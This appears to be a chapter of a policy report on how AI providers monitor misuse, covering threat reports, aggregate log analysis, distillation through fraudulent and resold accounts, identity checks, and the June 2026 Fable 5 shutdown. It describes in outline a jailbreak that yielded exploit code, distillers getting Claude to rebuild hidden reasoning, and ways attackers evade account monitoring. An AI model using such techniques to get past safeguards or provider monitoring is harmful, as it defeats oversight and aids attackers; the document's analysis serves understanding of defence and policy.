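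In practice, false alarms also cluster. A security firm that tests its clients' networks may set off the same classifier all day and reach any threshold a provider could reasonably choose. Grouping alerts reduces the number of cases to what people can review, but a person still has to distinguish the security firm from an attacker.

### The threat reports of 2026

In a later study published by Anthropic, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 for risk. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. GTG-1002 used 30 known attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but scored 100 because it had automated the steps between techniques. A monitor that only counted techniques would have underrated its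 risk.

The paper acknowledges that the increase may partly reflect better detection. It also covers only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify. The figures therefore describe the attackers that Anthropic caught and understood, and cannot show how common misuse is.

Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. One group, GTG-20006, appears to be part of Russian state espionage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and kept rebuilding it until the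 products could not detect it.

Anthropic made this case easier to check than GTG-1002 by including a section for indicators of compromise and naming the group's malware. In July, a Microsoft report had also described one of the group's methods, which used hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices.

Another case in the same report shows a weakness in grouping requests by account. Criminals linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters stole *API keys*, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to a provider, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared under an innocent customer's name, so checking that customer's identity would not have helped. The *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026) also lists theft of AI serving capacity among current threats.

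OpenAI's recent reports mostly concern covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators' posts attracted almost no attention. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which described their aims and their plans to avoid detection on social media. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-written posts and uncovered a much larger operation around a supposed think tank in Israel.

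In October, OpenAI banned accounts behind two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them produce propaganda with it. OpenAI could read the plans, while a social media company would have seen only the posts. However, operators have a motive to exaggerate their success when reporting to a superior.

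Google has a wider view of misuse than the other developers because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) therefore covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as of Gemini. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that Google's analysts believe the attack was the first with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The hackers' system combined frontier models with models they hosted themselves. The evidence Otto describes came from the hackers' code and from victims' data on one of the hackers' servers, and none of it required a model provider's logs.

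Other groups also run models where no provider can monitor them. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that a China-linked group attacking US medical facilities hosted a model on cloud machines it had broken into, so the cloud company's customer records would have led investigators to another victim. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises open-weight models that run locally. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

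### What the logs show in aggregate

A classifier finds only the kinds of misuse it was built to detect. To find others, Anthropic developed Clio, which summarises large numbers of conversations without having staff read them (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first extracts the topic and other features of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few users and arranges the rest into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

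Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but similar prompts across the accounts revealed the network. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on part of the traffic through its own API and restricts the results to authorised staff. These runs exclude some customers, including trusted organisations with zero data retention.

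Anthropic can also use the same logs for economic research. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, it analysed a sample of one million API exchanges from August 2025. In 77% of them, the customer gave Claude a task to complete with little or no back-and-forth, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. About 44% of the API exchanges involved computing or mathematical tasks, mostly programming.

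Without these figures, a government that wants to know which jobs companies are automating would have to rely on surveys of managers, who may not know or remember what their software does. But the figures cover only one developer's customers, and only those who use its own API.

### The privacy objection

A provider has to examine everyone's requests to find a few attackers, including the source code, contracts and medical records that businesses send it. In the example above, the classifier flags about 1,100 harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. Any of these false alarms could lead to a stranger reading a customer's confidential text.

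Stored text also creates risks that the provider does not fully control, because hackers could steal it and courts can demand it. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT and API logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not apply to API customers with zero data retention.

Monitoring also gives the provider power over what its customers say. One of the Chinese operations that OpenAI stopped in June spread the claim that data centres raise household electricity bills. Many Americans believe this, and OpenAI, which needs data centres, would prefer they did not. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate but objected to foreign operators posing as Americans. This seems a fair reason for a ban, but only OpenAI saw the prompts, so the public has to trust its account.

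Defenders of monitoring reply that software does nearly all of the reading, and that limits on staff access such as Anthropic's make casual snooping difficult. Clio limits what staff see even further, since most of its users see only descriptions of large groups of conversations. These measures protect customers from curious employees much better than from a court order or a theft, because the text is still stored.

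Another reply is that the people attackers target also have a right to privacy. GTG-20006 stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The people in those records had not agreed to anything with Anthropic, and they could be harmed more if it missed the theft than most customers could be by an automated scan.

Keeping text for a shorter time would reduce the risk to customers but limit what investigators could find. Anthropic and OpenAI normally keep API text for 30 days, which would let an investigator reconstruct all three weeks of attacks made with the stolen key. If the text were kept for only one day, the investigator would see just the last day of the attacks. If the customer had zero data retention, there would be no stored text to show what the thief had done with the key.

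## Fraudulent accounts and identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

A provider's logs link every request to an account, but the customer named on the account may not be the one sending the requests, or may not exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. Anthropic does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so none of the three could have bought it openly.

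### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Each prompt looked harmless on its own. A typical one told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete, transparent reasoning, a request many businesses might make. The purpose became clear only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic then had to identify who was behind the accounts. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to connect, but the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies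 had seen the same users on their own platforms.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters most often used to open accounts.

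### What the accused and the sceptics replied

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, accepted that the traffic was real but doubted its importance. He judged in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have barely affected its next model. He estimated that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly through MiniMax. That could improve a model noticeably, since a comparable Olmo 3 dataset held 20 billion.

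Lambert also argued that distillation matters less than it used to. The best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and text from another model cannot replace those attempts. But Claude can still help at this stage. DeepSeek had used it to grade answers, and distillers can also have it write the tasks that a model practises on.

The Chinese government has maintained that Chinese companies did nothing wrong and that everyone distils. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, made both points in reply to accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ministry repeated them in September and accused the US of "double standards", according to the Associated Press (2026).

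American companies disagree about distillation. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter defending it as a normal research method and asking policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised copying, according to an AI-generated summary by Caixin Global (2026). Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general, but objects to the fraud and secrecy. The summary also cites a Chinese intellectual property specialist, who said US companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. If that is right, closing accounts is one of the few remedies a provider has.

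### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July alone, the largest campaign it had measured. The additional 122 million exchanges would have taken about 40 days at the campaign's peak rate of nearly 3 million a day. Either Alibaba continued near that rate for well over a month after the letter, or Anthropic had missed much of the traffic at first. In both cases, account bans do not appear to have worked quickly. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to another.

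The September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives enough figures for four of them to estimate how hard each account worked.

| Company and period (2026) | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | nearly 300,000 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | about 13 |
| Z.ai, ten days in June | 273 | about 770,000 | about 280 |
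| Alibaba, busiest day | more than 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 |

A programmer using a coding agent can send hundreds of requests a day, so even Alibaba's accounts might not have stood out by volume. Moonshot's accounts were less active than those of many ordinary users. They also carried real work, because Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saving some of the exchanges for training. Such requests would lack the repetition that exposed the earlier campaigns, so Anthropic would have to find them by linking the accounts.

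Some of Anthropic's newer defences make stolen answers less useful, no matter who receives them. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, along with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's servers retrieve the original. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

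On 8 September, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not claim that it directed them. The accusations therefore no longer come only from competitors, though the advisory may still draw on the competitors' logs. Caixin Global's summary describes OpenAI and Anthropic as leading champions of the investigation. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations but did not dispute the advisory's account of how the requests travelled, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

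### Resellers and shared accounts

The accused companies mostly reached Claude through resellers, also called proxy services or transfer stations. A reseller opens accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or uses API keys stolen from real businesses. Customers send requests to the reseller's server, which forwards each one through one of the accounts and returns the answer. The provider sees the reseller's network address and whatever name is on the account. If the provider closes that account, the reseller switches to another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

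Reselling access weakens the account-level monitoring described in the previous section. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour using the account to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. A risk score for the account would have combined the behaviour of all these customers, and closing it would have cut them all off without identifying who wrote the application.

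Sometimes the user does not know which company is handling the request. Someone whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance camera records to what they thought was Moonshot's Kimi and asked it to analyse one person's movements. Moonshot passed the request to Claude. Anthropic could read it, although the user had no account with Anthropic and had not chosen Claude.

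Sharing an account is simpler. A company buys one subscription and shares the login among its staff, so the person who passed the identity check may be only one of many users. The US advisory describes single accounts being used from many network addresses.

Honest business customers also send requests written by other people, such as the users of a chatbot built on the API, so an account whose requests vary widely in topic and writing style could belong to a reseller or to a popular product. The provider could require business customers to identify their users, but a reseller that lied about its own identity would probably lie about its customers too. A US proposal for cloud computing would impose a similar requirement on foreign resellers.

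### Bank checks compared with AI companies' checks

Banks have long had to deal with customers who act for someone else, and know-your-customer rules reflect this. Under US rules, a bank collects a customer's name, address and identifying number (*identification*) and checks them against documents or databases (*verification*). If the customer is a company, the bank usually also has to identify its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it, including anyone who owns at least a quarter of it and one person who runs it.

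The bank also assigns the customer to a *risk tier* and checks riskier customers more closely. It then keeps comparing the account's activity with what it knows about the customer (*continuing review*). It must keep *records* and report suspicious dealings to the government.

OpenAI's equivalent began in April 2025 as Verified Organization, which gave API customers access to its advanced models if they showed a government-issued ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current version, which can include checks on the business as well as the person. Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, and its *Identity verification on Claude* lists what it asks of individuals and organisations. The table compares these checks with a bank's.

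| Part of KYC | Bank | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Every customer, on opening an account | Customers who want certain models, features or programmes | "A few use cases", and accounts that show signs of abuse |
| Verification | Documents or databases | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie; may check business and tax registers | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie; business registration number |
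| Beneficial ownership | People who own or control a company | Not on the published list; unspecified risk screening | Not on the published list |
| Risk tiers | By customer, product and country | Mainly by model, with vetted access for cybersecurity | Mainly by model, with Mythos closed to the public |
| Continuing review | Activity compared with the customer's profile | Usage monitoring | Usage monitoring, which can trigger an identity check |
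| Records and reports | Several years by law; suspicious dealings go to government | Company policy and contracts; mostly voluntary reports of misuse | Company policy and contracts; mostly voluntary reports of misuse |

Anthropic and OpenAI examine identity documents much as a bank does, but they let most customers start using their services first, while a bank checks customers before serving them. A bank normally refuses an account to anyone who fails, but OpenAI tells customers who fail verification that they can keep the access they already have. Both companies accept driving licences, which often do not establish nationality.

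The lack of questions about ownership matters more for distillation. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Checking that the shell company was properly registered might have found nothing wrong, but asking who owned it could have exposed the link, or at least forced MiniMax to lie in writing. Anthropic also needs to know who owns a customer to enforce its ban on Chinese companies' subsidiaries.

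AI companies have an advantage over banks in continuing review because they can usually read a customer's requests, while a bank sees that money moved and must infer why. Anthropic traced two accounts to state-supported research on toxins because the researchers had told Claude about their programmes. A genuine-looking document at sign-up would have revealed much less.

### Vetted access to the most capable models

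OpenAI and Anthropic tie their strictest checks mostly to what a model can do, whereas banks set risk tiers largely by who the customer is and where it operates. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, gives vetted researchers and organisations more permissive models for defensive work such as analysing malware, according to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards.

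Vetting a person does not help if someone else takes over the account. Since 1 September, individual members of OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme have had to sign in with a *hardware passkey*, a secret locked inside a physical device. Those without one return to the standard level of access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. When OpenAI announced its first sign-in requirement for these members, it let organisations attest instead that their own sign-in systems resisted phishing, so it relied on their word for security that individuals had to set up on their accounts.

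A passkey makes an account harder to steal and less convenient to share, but a member can still sign in and pass on other people's requests. A passkey also does not protect an API key, which a thief can copy and use.

Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models, which gives it a chance to check customers before their first request. It doesn't have that chance when someone opens an ordinary account with a stolen card. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, although seven companies had distilled models on general sale. This suggests that restricting access helps, but having fewer users may explain the difference as well as any vetting does.

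The biology cases also support vetting users. Anthropic's classifiers let most of the toxin research through because they were designed to stop novices from making known weapons. The same research could have led to painkillers or to poisons, and it was impossible to tell which from the text. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, whose institutions it can check.

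### Which customers face a check

OpenAI's verification applies directly to businesses that use its API, but only when they want something that requires it. A business that uses only unrestricted models may never have to show an identity document. Approval covers only the organisation and product concerned, so a company with several accounts may have to repeat the process.

Anthropic's April identity checks were aimed at individuals. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* says they apply to select users in use cases that Anthropic did not specify. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* says the privacy policy that set out the verification framework took effect on 8 July and covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, which are consumer plans. Early reports said that API and business customers were exempt.

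That exemption no longer seems complete. By August, Anthropic's help page described checks on businesses as well as individuals, but did not say which plans either applied to. In September, Anthropic added that its systems may require identification when they detect signs of resale, or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and that it bans accounts that fail to provide it. This probably covers API accounts too, since resellers use the API heavily. The published evidence shows that Anthropic checks some individual subscribers, and suggests that it checks API customers mainly when they look suspicious.

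A company that buys Claude through a cloud platform may face neither check, since on some platforms the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, knows the customer. The resellers in Anthropic's February report had used both cloud platforms and Anthropic's own API.

### What the checks cost

Identity checks exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer wrote that the system had rejected a Taiwanese identity card because the card was in Chinese and the account in English, then refused a second attempt with a passport. Another user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photograph of the card and found that the organisation could not try again. According to OpenAI's help page, nobody can manually override a result.

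People post on such forums when something has gone wrong, so these cases do not show how often checks fail. They do suggest that failed checks hurt developers working alone the most. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a large company whose first applicant fails may be able to put forward someone else, if the system allows another attempt, but a developer working alone cannot.

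A business that fails an identity check knows it has a problem to fix, but customers can also come under suspicion without knowing it. The US advisory suggested that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web pointed out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

Anthropic checks identities through Persona, an outside company that holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. It does not train models on this data. Posts on OpenAI's forum also refer to Persona, so a theft from one supplier could affect customers of both AI companies. Gadget Review reports that Persona also collects facial measurements, which people cannot change after a theft as they can a password.

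The checks may also push customers towards providers that require less identification. No published figure shows how many have left for this reason, and OpenAI's practice of letting unverified customers keep their existing access probably limits the number. Distillers switch models when a provider makes their work harder. For example, Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Someone put off by an identity check could similarly choose a provider that does not require one.

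Requiring identification only for the most capable models reduces this risk, because customers have fewer alternatives to them. This works only until open-weight models catch up, which Mozilla estimates takes about four months.

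## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A provider can close one customer's account or withdraw a model from every customer at once. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for everyone. The US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Most customers had no access to the models until July.

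### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was offered only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Trump administration, according to Tech Policy Press.

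The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

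Fable 5 also became unavailable on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic does not receive customers' requests on Amazon's cloud, but it could still withdraw the model there, because cutting off access requires much less information than monitoring does. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

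### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government gave no public explanation at the time. Reuters saw the letter and reported in Dawn that the stated concern was possible use of the models by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

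Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws in it. It added that these flaws were minor and already known, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Its own approach was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people using them, which is why it had required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5.

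This first account did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relies on press reports to describe a more serious concern, that the jailbreak gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on eight other models, and all of them could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. A Chinese intelligence service could therefore have got this help from a Chinese model on its own machines. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5. A more patient attacker might have got more. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed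 an open letter calling the threat overstated.

The order is easier to defend as an emergency measure. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives the argument that officials who fear a jailbreak should stop foreign access first and assess the technical merits later. A government can allow a hosted model back within a day, but it cannot undo a break-in. This reasoning supports a shutdown of a few days better than one of 18 days, although Anthropic spent part of that time building a new safeguard.

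### Whether using a model is an export

US export-control law requires a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, or to release controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a *deemed export*). The Commerce Department can send a single company a private *"is informed" letter* telling it that it now needs a licence for specified dealings. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick's letter required a licence for every destination and every foreign person.

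According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Although this second power concerns particular countries, Lutnick used it to restrict access for Canadians and Britons too.

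A more basic question is whether the customer of a hosted model receives an export at all. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 to draft a contract, they receive the text of the contract, but the model's weights stay on the server. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

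The government could argue that the export is the model's output. Its rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include software for cyberattacks. Lawfare suggests this definition arguably covers an answer that would help someone carry out an attack. The contract would still be harmless under that reading, so a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends partly on how serious the jailbreak was.

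In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the public-notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, partly on the grounds that the department had exceeded its powers. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It described the harm to its business as "existential". Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion dropped the suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*,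 2026), so the court did not rule on whether remote use is an export, and the department can make the same claim again.

### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had taken a gentler approach in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing new models.

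The Commerce Department then imposed a licence requirement on one developer. This did not breach the executive order, which says only that its own framework creates no licensing power and leaves departments' existing legal powers intact. But it changed what "voluntary" meant in practice. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), the order sets no penalties for staying out of the framework, though a developer that did so might be at a disadvantage for government contracts. After 12 June, developers also had to consider that the government might take a model off the market. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, at the government's request.

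Early access might not have prevented the dispute. Agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold, so they were not yet required to have one when Fable 5 went on sale. According to Anthropic, the US government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

### How access returned

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. The exemption was workable because there were few partners, Anthropic knew who they were, and nobody had to check each user's nationality.

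| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General sale | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Off for all customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Back on Anthropic's own services, with the clouds to follow | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others |

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the case for a worldwide shutdown looks weaker.

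Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, a description that resembles licensing. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the detailed terms are secret. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not define either condition more precisely or give Anthropic a right to a hearing.

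The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The provider's servers are a chokepoint for a hosted model. Anthropic could stop all use within hours and later add a new classifier for every user. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the government could have ordered American companies to stop hosting the model, but anyone abroad with a copy could have kept running it without the new classifier.

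But Anthropic could not apply the order only to the people it targeted, because it did not know the nationality of the person behind each request. An API key usually identifies a business, and an American business may have foreign staff, as Legion did. The driving licences that Anthropic accepts from individuals would not have established their nationality either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users. Steptoe, another law firm, observed that global firms might have to decide which lawyers can use which tools based on citizenship instead of role. A provider that knew its users' nationalities could comply with a narrower order, but it would have to hold sensitive data on millions of people, and foreign employees could lose tools that their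 colleagues keep.

### Whether customers and governments turned away

Customers of Vercel's gateway took up Fable 5 quickly. In its first four days, they sent it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8. When it returned in July, its daily volume was almost exactly the same as before, although nine in ten of the teams using it that month had not used it before. Vercel reports that it soon accounted for 13.2% of spending on the gateway, second only to Opus 4.8.

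Vercel concluded that the work had returned but the customers were different. This doesn't show that the first customers had left for good, because few teams had had time to try the model before the shutdown. Suppose 100 teams used it in June. Nine in ten of July's users would be new if all 100 came back and 900 others joined, but also if only 10 came back and 90 others joined.

The rise of open-weight models on the gateway doesn't settle the question either. Their share of tokens rose again in July, but it had been climbing since April. Z.ai also released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model for long tasks, four days after the shutdown, and the model's daily volume grew about fiftyfold by the end of June. Some customers may have tried it because they had lost Fable 5, but it cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8 and would probably have attracted many of them anyway.

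Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. But the European Commission had published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, before the order. Under that plan, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard.

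Even before the shutdown, a November 2025 Gartner survey cited by SiliconANGLE (2026) found that 61% of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe planned to shift towards local cloud providers for geopolitical reasons. The shutdown gave companies another reason to do so, but there is much better evidence that it alarmed them than that any of them changed models because of it.

Companies could not have kept Fable 5 by running it in a local cloud. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, points out that running an American service in a French data centre does not stop the US government from having it switched off. A company that wants protection from such an order needs a model whose weights it already holds, or a supplier outside American control.

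### Dependence and arbitrary power

The shutdown gave critics of concentration an example. When many businesses and public bodies rely on a few American companies, one letter to one of those companies can disrupt everyone who relies on it, including people with no connection to the suspected danger. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5. The French council lists earlier cases involving other software. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions.

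Companies can reduce this risk without giving up hosted models. Most large companies already use several model families, and Spencer Fane recommends contracts that require suppliers to show they can switch to another model. Switching helps less if the second supplier is also American, since the government could send it a similar letter. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggested to Nolan that Europe build smaller, more efficient models and form alliances. She questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points with the best American models would be worth the cost.

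The worry about arbitrary power is stronger because the same administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February and March, after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude, the administration labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled these measures illegal. She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".

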